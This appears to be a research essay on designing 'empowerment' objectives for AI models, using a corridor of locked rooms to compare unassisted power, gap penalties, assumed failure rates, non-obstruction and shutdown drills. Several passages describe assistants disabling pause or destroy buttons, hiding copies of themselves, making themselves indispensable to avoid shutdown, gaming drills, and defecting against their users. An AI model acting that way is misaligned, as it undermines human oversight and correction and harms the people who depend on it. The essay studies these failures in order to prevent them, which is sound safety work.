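where x is the person's resources, s is the condition of their society, c is their own characteristics and f is the way they use what they have. The person's freedom is the set of all the results b they could reach by choosing among the resources and uses open to them.

An AI system counts as one of these resources if, for example, the person can buy it. In one of London and Heidari's examples, strong legs allow someone to live safely in a two-storey house. A robot that carried them upstairs would give them the same option, but the robot belongs to x and the legs to c. Because the two are separate, taking the robot out of x shows what the person could do without it. But the model treats c as constant, so someone would have to update c if the person's legs grew weaker from lack of use.

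London and Heidari also hold that people are entitled to a basic minimum in each important area of life, rather than putting every area on a single scale. If insulin is in one of the 15 rooms, losing access to that room lowers the goal-counting measure by 0.09 bits, the same as losing any other. A basic minimum would treat the insulin separately, much as Pettit's basic liberties would. London and Heidari also list domination among the ways assistance can go wrong, along with coercion, deception, exploitation and unjustified paternalism.

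Participants in an online debate about giving AI the goal of empowering people discussed whether someone who has to bargain with such an AI has any power. One argued that the plan has failed if people must overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something they might reasonably want. This participant gave the example of a person who wants to give up some of their power, which an AI that always tries to increase it would resist. The plan would then need *corrigibility*, meaning that the AI accepts correction, but empowerment was supposed to make corrigibility unnecessary.

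Another participant replied that nobody would have to negotiate, because the AI would already want people to have more options. It might even conclude that the best way to empower them was to hand over all its computing resources and cease to exist.

In the situation the reply describes, the AI would be a kindly master, because people would keep their options only as long as it wanted them to. The AI could solve this by handing its resources over to people, but the objective gives it little reason to do so.

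## Can the objective score people as if the assistant were gone?

A designer can give the assistant a reason to hand things over by leaving its future help out of the score. To compute unassisted power, the designer makes one change to Heitzig and Potham's calculation, replacing the assistant's policy with one that does nothing, or "passes", from the present state on.

Write C₀(s, g) for the discounted chance that the person reaches goal g from state s once the assistant has stopped. The rule is the same as for C, except that the assistant passes at every step. Unassisted power is then

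U(s) = log₂ [ C₀(s, g₁)^ζ + C₀(s, g₂)^ζ + … ]

For the person behind the heavy door, whose assistant opens it when they knock, C is 0.729 but C₀ is 0. If the assistant instead planes the door down until the person can push it open in one step and walk out in the next, C and C₀ are both 0.81.

Whatever the assistant has already changed counts, because it is part of the state. Examples are a key in the person's pocket and, if the designer's description of the state includes what people know, a skill they have learned. An offer to open room 7 tomorrow doesn't count, and neither does a half-cut key.

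When the assistant plans, it still predicts where its own actions will lead, but it scores each state along the way as though its help ended there. Teaching someone to drive therefore raises the score as the person learns.

The change also removes a circularity. In the original objective, the assistant's policy affects the person's measured power, and that power shapes the policy. C₀ doesn't depend on the assistant's policy, so a designer with a good model of the world could calculate it once, before training.

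### Three objectives in the corridor

In the corridor with 15 locked rooms, the assistant opens any room on request under plan A and cuts three keys under plan B. Two more plans help separate the possible objectives. Under "keys plus service", the assistant has time to both cut the three keys and open the other 12 rooms on request. Under "keys plus obstruction", it cuts the keys and then holds every door shut while it is active.

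#### Unassisted power alone

The simplest objective is to maximise only U. Plan A then scores 0, and each of the other three plans scores 2. This fixes the original fault, but the assistant has no reason to open the other 12 rooms, and no reason not to hold the doors shut. In the calculation it lets go of the doors as soon as it passes, so the person gets credit for three keys that they can't use. The objective would be better suited to an assistant that installs something and leaves than to one that stays.

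#### A floor

The designer could instead maximise assisted power while keeping unassisted power above a set level. Heitzig and Potham mention using their long-term measure in a similar way, as a limit on a robot that otherwise works out what its user wants and helps them get it. But their measure includes the robot's future help, so it would allow plan A, and the limit has to use unassisted power to rule that plan out.

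With a floor of 2 bits, the assistant rejects plan A and chooses keys plus service, which gives the person 4 bits. With a floor of 3 bits, none of the four plans qualifies. Heitzig and Potham warn that such constraints can leave a robot with no permissible solution.

An obvious choice for the floor is the power the person had before the assistant came. This would stop the assistant from eroding the person's abilities, but wouldn't require it to add any. Someone who started with three keys would have a floor of 2 bits, so the assistant couldn't let the keys get lost. But someone who started with no keys would have a floor of 0, which allows plan A.

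A floor on the total also allows bad trades. The assistant could replace the key to the room where the person keeps their insulin with a key to a broom cupboard, and the person would still have 2 bits. To prevent this, the designer could set a floor for each important goal, or give some goals more weight. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), a paper on discouraging AI systems from making unnecessary changes, suggests such weights because people care much more about being able to reach some states than others.

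#### A penalty on the gap

The third objective subtracts a multiple, λ (lambda), of the dependence gap from assisted power. With I for assisted power, the score is

I − λ(I − U) = (1 − λ)I + λU

For λ between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the two powers. Plan A scores 4(1 − λ) and plan B always scores 2, so plan B scores higher when λ exceeds 0.5.

| Plan | Assisted | Unassisted | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
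|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Plan B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Keys plus service | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Keys plus obstruction | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The penalty applies to all help that people rely on, but as the table shows, it gives the assistant a reason to withhold that help only when λ is above 1. For any λ below 1, opening another room on request still adds to the score, and keys plus service beats keys alone. At λ = 1, service adds nothing to the score, and the objective is the same as maximising unassisted power. Above 1, assisted power has a negative weight, so the assistant scores higher by withholding help, and at λ = 1.5 holding the doors shut gets the highest score.

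The objection also has some merit when λ is below 1 and the assistant has to choose between serving the person and giving them keys. At λ = 0.75, a bit of unassisted power is worth three bits of assisted power that will vanish with the assistant. The assistant then gives the person three rooms instead of 15, even if it would have worked faultlessly for 20 years. The designer has to choose λ, and an estimate of how often assistants fail would help.

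The penalty also makes slow work worthwhile. Suppose the assistant has no deadline and can cut all 15 keys, one per step, but opens no doors meanwhile. With λ = 0.5, plan A scores 2 at every step. Cutting keys scores 0 at first, matches plan A after the third key and reaches 4 after the fifteenth. If the assistant simply adds up its scores with a discount factor of 0.9, cutting keys scores about 25.7 and plan A scores 20. Under the original objective, the later scores from cutting keys never made up for the low early ones.

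An assistant with this penalty also has less reason to keep itself running. With λ = 0.5, the score under plan A falls by 2 when the assistant stops, compared with 4 under the original objective. The assistant still has some reason to keep running even when only unassisted power counts, because it can't cut any more keys after it stops.

### What counts as doing nothing?

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a helper to give another agent more choice. In its simplest form, their measure counts the states the other agent could reach within a certain number of steps. In one grid world, an apple lies behind a door that is open only while the helper stands on a switch. When the helper looked far enough ahead, it learned to go to the switch and stay there, and the other agent got the apple.

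Whether this open door counts as a durable option depends on what "passing" means. If the helper passes by standing still, it stays on the switch, so the door stays open and the dependence gap is zero. If passing means removing the helper's body from the grid, the door shuts.

Removing the helper's body from the calculation causes the opposite error in another of their tests, where the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a narrow hallway. Some versions of the helper that looked only a short way ahead stood in the entrance and blocked it, because the other agent would have had fewer places to go once inside. If the calculation removes the helper's body, it treats the hallway as clear, so blocking it does not lower the score. A designer could calculate the person's chance of reaching each goal both with and without the helper's body, and keep the lower one. The person would then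 get no credit for a door that the helper's weight is holding open, or for a hallway that the helper is blocking.

Some assistants can't safely do nothing. If an assistant stops acting while driving a car on a motorway, the car crashes, so the passenger's unassisted power is close to zero whatever else the assistant has done for them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* describes a related problem in which an agent escapes any penalty for damage that doing nothing would also have caused. The paper suggests a better default, such as following the road, but adds that a default that works for every task is hard to define.

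Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give the example of an AI system running an electricity network, where simply switching the system off could be dangerous. They think shutdown should ideally include a responsible return of control to the user. If the calculation assumes such a handover, unassisted power measures what people keep after a planned shutdown. They might keep much less after a sudden breakdown, so a designer worried about breakdowns should leave the handover out of the calculation.

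### Withdrawn now, or never switched on?

Unassisted power is the power people would have if the assistant stopped now. This can differ from the power they would have had if nobody had ever switched it on. Liu and colleagues, for example, found that people who lost a chatbot did worse than people who had never used it.

In this example, a person began with three keys, or 2 bits. An assistant has been opening all 15 rooms for them, and they have since lost two of the keys. The example assumes that without the assistant they would have kept all three keys and cut no new ones.

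| Situation | Power |
|---|---|
| The assistant keeps helping | 4 bits |
| The assistant withdraws now | 1 bit |
| Nobody ever switched the assistant on | 2 bits |

The person would lose 3 bits if the assistant stopped. Two of those bits are options the assistant added, and the third is an ability the person would still have if the assistant had never come.

A poorly chosen baseline can hide the lost bit. Suppose the assistant mustn't knowingly reduce the person's unassisted power below its current level, and the designer resets that level every month. If the person loses a key each month while the assistant does nothing, the floor falls from 2 bits to 1.6 and then to 1, and the assistant never breaks the rule.

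Comparing the person's life with one in which nobody switched the assistant on would reveal this, but somebody has to imagine that other life. After ten years without an assistant, the person might have trained as a locksmith or moved to another building. Researchers can estimate the difference for groups by randomly giving an assistant to some people and not others, but they can't do this for one person, who has no control group.

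It is easier to record what the person can do on the first day and never update the record, and this may be good enough for adults with settled skills. But a child who could do very little at six and can do no more without the assistant at 16 would still be above the floor.

Another weakness of a fixed floor is that, after raising the number of keys from three to five, the assistant could take two back without breaking the rule. Adding a small penalty on the gap would discourage this, because taking the keys back would lower the score.

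#### Would total dependence pass the test of non-obstruction?

In 2020 the AI researcher Alexander Turner proposed a test that compares an AI switched on with the same AI left off. The AI is *non-obstructive* if, for every goal in some broad set, the person does at least as well with it on as with it off.

This is stricter than a total in bits, because an assistant fails if it leaves the person worse at even one goal. An assistant that opened 12 new rooms but changed the lock on one the person could already enter would fail, even though it increased their power.

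But permanent service with total dependence would pass. Suppose a person starts with three keys, then loses them all while an assistant permanently provides access to all 15 rooms. They can reach all 16 goals with the assistant on, compared with the four they could have reached had it been off. No goal has become harder to reach, although their unassisted power has fallen from 2 bits to 0.

If the assistant stops after two years, the person can no longer enter the three rooms they once had keys for. The test detects this loss only if the comparison runs that long, but Turner suggests limiting the comparison to a reasonable period, such as a year.

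Carey and Everitt formalize the idea in a model where an AI acts, a human decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI then obeys or doesn't. Their test compares letting the AI continue with shutting it down *after* it has acted. This makes the test easier to pass for an assistant that has weakened someone's abilities, since a person who has lost all their keys is clearly better off letting the assistant continue.

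They prove that, in this model, non-obstruction comes down to two conditions. The AI must always shut down when asked, and it must ensure that the human asks whenever they would expect shutdown to leave them better off. The result covers changes in what the human wants, as long as those changes don't make the human less watchful.

Carey and Everitt point out that an AI can meet both conditions and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. They therefore add a third condition, *caution*, which requires that shutting the AI down wouldn't leave the human below an agreed neutral level of wellbeing. They propose an AI that earns as much reward as it can while meeting all three.

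Caution is similar to the floor on unassisted power, but it sets a floor on the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who knew this utility could build an AI to maximise it and would have little need for instructions. A floor on unassisted power avoids this difficulty by using a list of possible goals, but it does not account for how much the person cares about each goal unless the designer adds weights.

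### A control panel that nobody can work

In an online discussion about empowering people, one participant imagined an AI that gives someone the "control panel of the universe". The person could in principle do anything, but they aren't clever enough to operate the panel, and most of the buttons they're likely to press do something they don't want. This person would still score extremely high on empowerment.

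Heitzig and Potham's human model can allow for such mistakes, but to measure unassisted power it has to include the mistakes people make without the assistant. Suppose a panel has 32 buttons, each for a different goal. With an assistant there to explain the buttons, a person always presses the right one and has 5 bits of power. Alone, the person is nine times as likely to press the right button as any particular wrong one, and has 0.7 bits.

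If the designer uses the same human model for both calculations, the panel appears to give the person 5 bits that will outlast the assistant. With separate models, the calculation shows a gap of 4.3 bits, which the assistant can try to reduce. It could hand over a panel with only eight buttons, which would give this person 1.3 bits without help. Or it could train them to use the panel with 32 buttons, which would give them 4.2 bits without help if they became 99 times as likely to press the right button as any particular wrong one.

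C₀ also depends on how the person reacts to the withdrawal. Someone who has a key but is used to knocking may keep knocking after the assistant has stopped helping. If using the key takes two steps and γ is 0.9, C₀ is 0.81 for a person who uses it at once, 0.48 for one who knocks for five steps first, and 0 for one who never stops knocking. A model that doesn't let people notice that the help has ended would make cutting keys look pointless.

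An assistant that is always present rarely observes people working without it, so it gets little evidence about how they would manage alone. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour, and that these could lead to "wishful thinking". Here the convenient error is to assume that people would cope without the assistant.

In another online discussion, one participant doubted that the necessary model was practical, because modelling human irrationality might be most of the difficulty of making AI safe. Another replied that modelling irrationality was unnecessary and generally a mistake. The designer can't avoid it, at least when scoring unassisted power, because the value of the panel depends almost entirely on how often people press the wrong button. But this doesn't require a complete theory of human error, and for many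 tasks a record of how people do without the assistant would be enough.

### What disappears along with the assistant?

Suppose the assistant builds a second robot that opens any room on request. If the first robot then passes, the second still opens rooms for the person, so their unassisted power is 4 bits even though they have no keys. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a similar loophole in penalties for side effects. Armstrong argues that creating another agent "completely undermines" a penalty that compares an agent's action with doing nothing from now on.

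Carey and Everitt respond to this danger by counting an AI as shut down only if every agent it created has shut down as well. That requires a way to recognise such agents. In a comment under the post, Armstrong calls this a very tricky unsolved problem and suspects it has no solution. A copy of the robot is clearly another agent, unlike a wedge under a door, but a motor that opens the door at the press of a button is harder to classify.

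For the person in the corridor, whether the thing would stop working when the assistant did matters more than whether it counts as an agent. A motor with its own power supply would keep going, but a second robot that depends on the same company's servers would probably stop when the first did. A designer could therefore remove from the calculation anything likely to fail together with the assistant.

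The designer still has to choose which failure to imagine. Suppose a rival assistant would open 14 of the 15 rooms. If only the present assistant disappears, the person under plan A keeps log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, and plan A scores higher than plan B for every λ from 0 to 1. If all similar assistants disappear, the person under plan A has 0 bits, and plan B scores higher once λ exceeds 0.5.

If the objective assumes that only the assistant being scored is gone, several assistants can each score as harmless while together leaving people helpless. Suppose three companies offer the same service. Each assistant calculates that the person could turn to the other two, so none has a reason to cut keys. If a fault or a new law stops all three, the person loses everything the service provided.

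The same difficulty came up in discussions of non-obstruction. One reader pointed out that if someone hadn't switched on the AI, they might have switched on another just like it, so comparing "on" with "off" would show almost no difference. The reply was to ask what people could achieve by their own power over a limited time, such as a month, which amounts to removing all similar systems.

#### Models that users keep

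Some companies let people download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run the model on their own computers. If the company later closes or changes its online service, the downloaded copy still works as long as the user has a suitable computer and electricity. Imagine three people who need to read letters in a language they don't know. One uses an online assistant, one downloads a model that can translate, and one learns the language.

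| What disappears | Online assistant | Downloaded model | Learned language |
|---|---|---|---|
| This assistant only | Switches to a rival | Downloads another copy or a different model | Reads as before |
| Its provider | Switches to a rival, if there is one | Keeps the copy | Reads as before |
| All similar systems | Can't read the letters | Can't read the letters | Reads as before |

The downloaded model counts as a durable option if the designer removes only the provider, and as a revocable one if the designer removes every similar system. Both answers are reasonable. Having a copy protects people if the company goes bankrupt or changes its rules, but it doesn't stop them from forgetting how to do things, because a person who never practises translating will be just as rusty if the translator runs at home.

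The choice of which systems to remove would also affect what the assistant does. If the objective assumes that only the provider disappears, an assistant can raise its user's unassisted power by giving them a copy of itself, which may be much faster than teaching them. If it assumes that all similar systems disappear, giving them a copy doesn't raise the score, and the assistant has to teach or build something that works without AI. That would be a lot of effort to help someone read an occasional letter, but perhaps sensible for a hospital that needs to treat patients during an outage. A designer could use both assumptions, calculating a gap penalty with only the provider removed and a floor with all similar systems removed. The floor would cover just the few goals that people can't safely do without.

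## Can the assistant be made to plan for its own breakdown?

A designer can also keep Heitzig and Potham's objective but make the robot expect to break down. The robot then has to plan for what the person can do afterwards.

Heitzig and Potham propose a way to do this in an appendix to their 2026 paper. Their robot plans with a learned world model, which predicts what follows from each action. The designer adds a wrapper to that model so that, at every step, the robot has a probability δ (delta) of becoming defunct, either temporarily or for good. A defunct robot does nothing. They suggest a δ above 1 − γ, where γ is the robot's discount factor, and expect this to prevent policies that make people depend too much on the robot. The same appendix proposes a separate change for a robot that becomes corrupted and works against people.

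The failure rate δ affects the score in two ways. The smaller effect is that the robot might fail between a request and the opening of the door. If it has to keep working for three steps and δ is 0.01, the person's power under plan A, where the robot opens any of 15 rooms on request, falls from 4 bits to about 3.92. The larger effect is on the robot's long-term score, which covers the person's power at every future step, including those after the robot has failed, when the person has only their unassisted power.

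### How high must the failure rate be?

Heitzig and Potham don't work through an example, so the calculation below applies their formulas to the corridor. It compares two fixed plans, so it shows which one scores higher, not what a robot would learn to do. It assumes failures are permanent and ignores delay and the small effect just described. In plan B, the robot has already cut three keys.

A robot that is working now will still be working after t steps with probability (1 − δ)^t. Weighting each step by γ^t gives the share of discounted time that the person spends without the robot:

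share = γδ / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.0099/0.0199, or about 0.497. At Heitzig and Potham's suggested minimum, the robot therefore plans on being out of action for about half of its discounted future.

If the score adds up bits, plan A averages 4 × (1 − share), because the person has 4 bits until the failure and none afterwards. Plan B gives 2 bits throughout, so it scores higher when the share is above 0.5, which requires δ to be above about 0.0101. That threshold is almost exactly the suggested minimum, but only because plan A happens to offer twice as many bits as plan B.

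Plan B scores higher much sooner under Heitzig and Potham's own reward. For a single person, with the exponents for inequality and uncertainty all set to 1, the reward at each step is −2^(−I), or minus one divided by the number of goals the person can reach. The reward is −1/16 with 16 goals, −1/4 with four and −1 with one. Plan A is better than plan B by 3/16 while the robot works, but worse by 3/4, four times as much, after it fails. Plan B therefore scores higher when the share is above 0.2, which requires a δ of only about 0.0025.

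| Failure rate per step | Share of time without the robot | Plan A, average bits | Plan A, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 3.96 | −0.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 3.64 | −0.15 |
| 0.25% | 0.20 | 3.21 | −0.25 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 2.01 | −0.53 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.67 | −0.84 |

Plan B scores 2 bits and −0.25 in every row.

#### Why moments without power count for so much

Heitzig and Potham's axioms leave three ways to combine power over time. One adds up the bits, one favours uneven power, and the one Heitzig and Potham choose favours steady power.

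The resulting reward approaches zero as power grows but never reaches it, so extra goals add less and less. Suppose a person has 1 bit at each of two equally weighted moments. The reward is −1/2 at each, for a total of −1. If the person has 0 bits at one moment, that moment alone contributes −1, and no amount of power at the other can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham prove that the same holds between two people who each have 1 bit. With an exponent of 1, no increase in one person's power can make up for taking the other's last bit.

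A designer can make the reward even more protective. If the exponents for inequality between people and over time multiply to 2, plan B scores higher once the share passes 1/17, or at a δ of about 0.0006. Without a failure rate, this change makes a robot following plan A more likely to disable its pause button, but with one, the change also pushes the robot towards plan B, under which the robot leaves the button enabled.

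### A failure rate works like a gap penalty

When a robot fails permanently, the person keeps the durable options they had at that moment. If those options don't change afterwards and the score adds up bits, the failure rate has the same effect as the penalty on the dependence gap, with λ equal to the share of time without the robot. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, λ is about 0.5.

This lets the designer choose λ by asking how soon the assistant might fail. It also keeps λ below 1, so the assistant never gains by withholding help.

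The failure rate also shortens the robot's planning horizon, which can discourage slow work. The robot discounts later steps both for delay and for the chance that it will have failed by then, so its effective discount factor is γ(1 − δ), about 0.98 here instead of 0.99.

Suppose the robot could spend n steps teaching the person to open all 15 locks, but couldn't open any doors during the lesson. The person has no options beyond the corridor until the lesson ends, and 4 bits for good afterwards. Teaching beats plan A if

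[γ(1 − δ)]^n > (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

The left side is the discounted share of time for which the person has the skill, allowing for the chance that the robot fails before it finishes. The right side is the discounted share of time for which a robot that only opens doors keeps working. The result is the same for bits and for Heitzig and Potham's reward because the person has either 0 or 4 bits at every step.

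With γ = 0.99 and a 20-step lesson, teaching is better than serving only if the failure rate δ is between about 0.3 and 10.6 per cent. Below that range, the robot is likely to last long enough that serving is better. Above it, the robot is too likely to fail before the lesson ends. With a 40-step lesson, no failure rate makes teaching worthwhile at this γ, so the designer would have to make the robot more patient. Raising γ to 0.999 can make the 40-step lesson worthwhile.

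### Rare failures and short ones

At a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, plan A wins easily on either score, although the person will have nothing when the robot fails. The robot discounts that loss because it is probably thousands of steps away. Putting a realistic failure rate into the model may therefore not remove the person's dependence on the robot.

Plan B needs a δ of about 0.0025 under Heitzig and Potham's reward when γ is 0.99, which means about one permanent failure every 400 steps. Whether that rate is realistic depends on how long a step is. It is plausible for a commercial AI service if a step is a day, but if a step is a second, it means a permanent failure about every seven minutes.

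A more patient assistant switches to plan B at a lower failure rate, about 0.00025 with γ = 0.999 and about 0.000025 with γ = 0.9999. A designer who knows the assistant's actual failure rate could keep that rate and raise γ until the risk of failure affects which plan the assistant chooses.

Temporary failures have much less effect because the measure counts goals that the person can reach by waiting. Suppose a broken robot has a 10 per cent chance of working again at each step, so outages average ten steps. If the person's own discount factor is 0.99, each of the 15 rooms still has a capability of about 0.91 during an outage, and the person has about 3.7 bits, compared with 2 bits under plan B. Outages would have to average more than about 120 steps for the person to have less power during one than the three keys would give them.

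For many goals this is reasonable, since a person who wants a book from room 4 can usually wait until tomorrow. But someone who needs insulin tonight can't wait, and a goal such as "has insulin" doesn't include the deadline. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goals over a whole sequence of events within a fixed number of steps, so a goal can be to eat an apple after finishing a coffee. A designer could use the same method to write "has insulin by tonight". If goals don't include deadlines, the model should mostly use permanent failures, even though most real outages end.

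### What if the assistant can change the failure rate?

Suppose a robot following plan A really has a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step. It has time either to cut three keys or to fit itself with a backup battery that reduces the chance to 0.1 per cent. With the battery, plan A has an average reward of −0.15, while cutting the keys gives −0.25. The robot therefore fits the battery, which still leaves the person without a key if the robot fails.

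A battery benefits someone who relies on the robot. But the robot could also lower its failure rate by hiding copies of itself or, if it counts shutdown as a failure, by making itself harder to switch off. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to protect its own existence, and in their buttons example it usually disables the destroy button.

If the rate is fixed, no battery can change it. The robot then cuts the keys, because their value of −0.25 is higher than plan A's −0.53.

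The wrapper doesn't fully remove the robot's reason to protect itself, because the world model inside it may contain real dangers that the robot can avoid. Suppose one such danger would stop the robot in 1 per cent of steps. Without the wrapper, removing the danger cuts the share of time the person is without a working robot from 0.50 to zero. With the wrapper, which adds a fixed 1 per cent failure rate, removing the danger cuts it only from 0.66 to 0.50, so the gain from self-protection under plan A is about a third as large. Under plan B, self-protection gains nothing in this example, because the person has 2 bits whether the robot works or not.

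### Planning on a false belief

If the robot assumes a fixed failure rate high enough to change its plans, that rate will often be wrong. A person whose robot never fails then ends up with fewer rooms than they could have had, as with the gap penalty.

The false belief also affects decisions that have nothing to do with keys. A robot that expects to fail in 1 per cent of steps believes it has a 40 per cent chance of stopping during a 50-step car journey. It might refuse to drive anyone, even if it has never broken down. It might also avoid any other job that is dangerous to leave half finished.

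A robot that learned its failure rate from experience would soon abandon the assumed one. If δ were really 0.01, the chance of running for 1,000 steps without a failure would be about one in 23,000. Heitzig and Potham's wrapper avoids this problem because the failure rate is outside the part of the model that learns. But a more capable assistant could read its maintenance records and find that they contradict the model it plans with.

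The designer can get nearly the same behaviour without the false belief. At each step, the designer can add a reward for what the person would have if the robot stopped for good, weighted by γδ/(1 − γ), and lower the discount factor to γ(1 − δ). This ranks plans A and B the same way as the wrapper. δ then measures how much the designer cares about a breakdown, and the robot can hold accurate beliefs about how likely one is. The robot can also drive the car, as long as the designer leaves sudden stops on the road out of the added reward.

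### Has anyone tested it?

There seems to be no published test of the failure rate. Heitzig and Potham used a robot discount factor of 0.99 in their 2025 experiment with the locked door, and their list of settings includes no failure rate. In a November 2026 paper, Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues simulated 50,000 randomly generated situations using the same measure of power. Each situation lasts a single step, so a robot has no time to help and then break down.

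The closest experiment used artificial agents and no people. In *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained teams whose members might crash. In their simplest test, two agents had 20 steps to touch two buttons on a 10 × 10 grid. The team lost a point for every step and gained five for each button. Neither agent could see whether the other had crashed.

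Agents trained without crashes learned to touch one button each, which is the fastest way when both agents work. When one agent crashed, the other touched its own button and then wandered around. Agents trained with crashes also did the job when neither crashed, but when one did, the other touched both buttons.

Zhao and colleagues also tried different ways of setting the crash rate during training. One method raised the rate when the team was doing well and lowered it when the team was struggling. In battles in the video game *StarCraft II*, with crash rates of up to 10 per cent, this method gave steadier results than a fixed rate or one that rose on a schedule. A designer might likewise train an assistant with few failures at first and add more as it learns.

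This is evidence that agents trained only with reliable partners can come to rely on them too much, and that crashes in training can correct this. But the training changed the agents that had to cope with a partner's crash, whereas Heitzig and Potham's proposal has to make the agent that breaks down leave something useful behind. Zhao and colleagues decided at the start of each round which agents had crashed, so a crashed agent never had the chance to do that.

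A better test would use the door that springs shut, where the robot can press a button or spend ten steps fetching a wedge. Under the formula used for the lesson, with γ = 0.99, fetching the wedge should be the better choice once δ passes about 0.12 per cent. An experimenter could train one group of robots with no failures and another with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, then stop every robot halfway through a run and see which doors stay open. If the robots in both groups stood at the button, the proposal would fail in a very simple case.

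### The power-grid rule

Engineers already plan for breakdowns without having to believe one is about to happen. Operators of large power grids generally follow a rule called N−1, which requires the grid to keep running safely after losing any one major component, such as a generator or a line. An operator may think a particular generator is very unlikely to fail today, but must still keep enough power in reserve to replace it.

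Applied to an assistant, the rule would require that a person can still reach each essential goal after losing any one thing they rely on. Plan A fails for all 15 rooms, because the person depends on the robot to get into every one. Plan B fails too, because a person who loses the key to room 3 can't get in. Room 3 satisfies the rule if the person has a key and the robot will also open the door. A robot that followed the rule would therefore have a reason to hand over keys and keep offering to open doors.

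The rule is similar to a floor on unassisted power, but it covers each goal separately and also covers the loss of things other than the robot. Its drawback is that reserves stand idle most of the time. Requiring two ways to reach every goal would waste effort on goals that hardly matter, so the designer would still have to decide which ones are essential.

Counting components can also give a false sense of safety. Two power lines on the same towers can come down in one storm, so operators may plan for losing both together. Likewise, an electronic key that checks with the robot's server before opening the door wouldn't count as a second way in.

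### Shutdown drills

People can also find out what they could still do without the assistant by switching it off for a while. Hospitals regularly test their emergency generators, and Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its servers at random, so that its engineers have to build services that survive the loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes tested procedures for switching to alternatives among the things that make stopping an AI system less disruptive.

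A drill measures people's power without the assistant more directly than a model can. It shows whether people notice that the help has stopped, can find their keys and still know how to use them. It also gives the designer data on how people behave without help, and gives people some practice. Liu and colleagues in effect ran a short drill when they removed the chatbot from the sidebar without warning.

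Ordinary usage records can't replace a drill. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose monitoring people's power from logs, using how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing and how many of the listed goals a typical stretch of activity satisfies, intended or not. From these two figures they calculate a lower bound on how many bits of information the outcome gives about the person's goal. If each of the 16 goals in the corridor is equally common, this bound for plan A is the full 4 bits on an ordinary day and 0 during a drill. However, the bound can be far below the person's actual power. For a person with three keys, it is only about 0.26 bits during a drill, although their power is 2 bits. Designers should count the reachable goals directly when they can.

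If a drill lasts only an hour, people may put off whatever they needed the assistant for, and the drill won't reveal that they depend on it. If they know the date, they can ask the assistant to open every door the day before. Random dates prevent this, as long as the assistant can't predict them either.

Rewarding the assistant for good drill results could lead it to prepare people only for the drill. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a similar warning about their own figure, which they want designers to use for monitoring, not training.

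Drills could also make the robot's belief in its own failure partly true, since the designer would sometimes switch it off. But the robot would come back after each drill, and brief absences do little to favour keys over service. To favour keys, the designer would still need to include permanent failures in the model.

Some drills would be too dangerous to run on real work. If a hospital went a week without the assistant that calculates its drug doses, patients could be harmed. Instead, staff can calculate the doses without the assistant, as an exercise, and compare their answers with the assistant's before anyone gives a patient the drug.

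## What if the assistant turns against the person instead of stopping?

A shutdown drill shows how people manage when the assistant is off, but not how they would manage if it stayed on and worked against them. That could happen if, for instance, a criminal broke into the assistant or its owner gave it new instructions.

Keys that protect a person from withdrawal, in which the assistant stops, may not protect them from defection, in which it stays active and tries to reduce their power. Suppose the corridor with 15 locked rooms also has a master bolt that the assistant controls, and the bolt holds every door shut even against someone with a key. Under plan B, the three keys give the person 2 bits whether the assistant helps or breaks down. If it turns against them, it closes the bolt and they have 0 bits.

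Under plan C, the assistant instead spends its time cutting one key and giving the person the only handle that works the bolt. The person can then stay in the corridor or enter one room. These two options amount to 1 bit, and the assistant can't use the bolt to change that.

| Plan | While the assistant helps | After it stops | If it turns against the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: opens any room on request | 4 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
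| B: cuts three keys | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| C: hands over one key and the bolt | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An assistant with Heitzig and Potham's objective chooses plan A, and one whose objective counts only unassisted power chooses plan B. Under either objective, the assistant has no reason to give up the bolt.

### Scoring by the worst case

One way to make plan C the preferred plan is to use the worst-case score that the republican view of freedom supports. This score rates each goal by its lowest chance of success under any behaviour of the assistant. Plans A and B then score 0 bits, and plan C scores 1 bit.

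The result depends on whether the hostile assistant knows where the person is going. Suppose it has a small bolt that fits one door at a time instead of the master bolt, and the person has three keys. If the assistant has to choose a door before it knows where the person is going, the person can still reach the corridor and two rooms, which makes about 1.6 bits. If it can watch the person walk towards a door and bolt that one first, the person can't get into any room. Taking the lowest chance separately for each goal gives the second result, which is the safer assumption if the assistant can see the person.

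The main weakness of worst-case scoring appears when the assistant is very capable. Such an assistant could jam the locks, take the key out of the person's hand or stand in the doorway. Plan C then also scores 0, as does everything else the assistant might do. An assistant that maximised this score would have no reason to leave someone with three keys instead of none, or to improve things gradually. If it has five ways of keeping a door shut and gives up four of them, the score is still 0.

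The calculation gives the designer no guidance unless it limits how hostile the assistant can be. One way is to limit how long the hostility lasts. Suppose a caretaker would notice the trouble, remove the assistant and open the bolt within 20 steps. A person with three keys then only has to wait. If their discount factor is 0.99 and ζ = 2, each room adds 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, to the sum, and plan B is worth about 1.6 bits in the worst case. Plan A is still worth nothing, because nobody opens doors after the caretaker has removed the assistant. Plan B beats plan C as long as the caretaker arrives within about 54 steps. This assumes that the assistant can't stop the caretaker from coming, which is harder to believe the more capable the assistant is.

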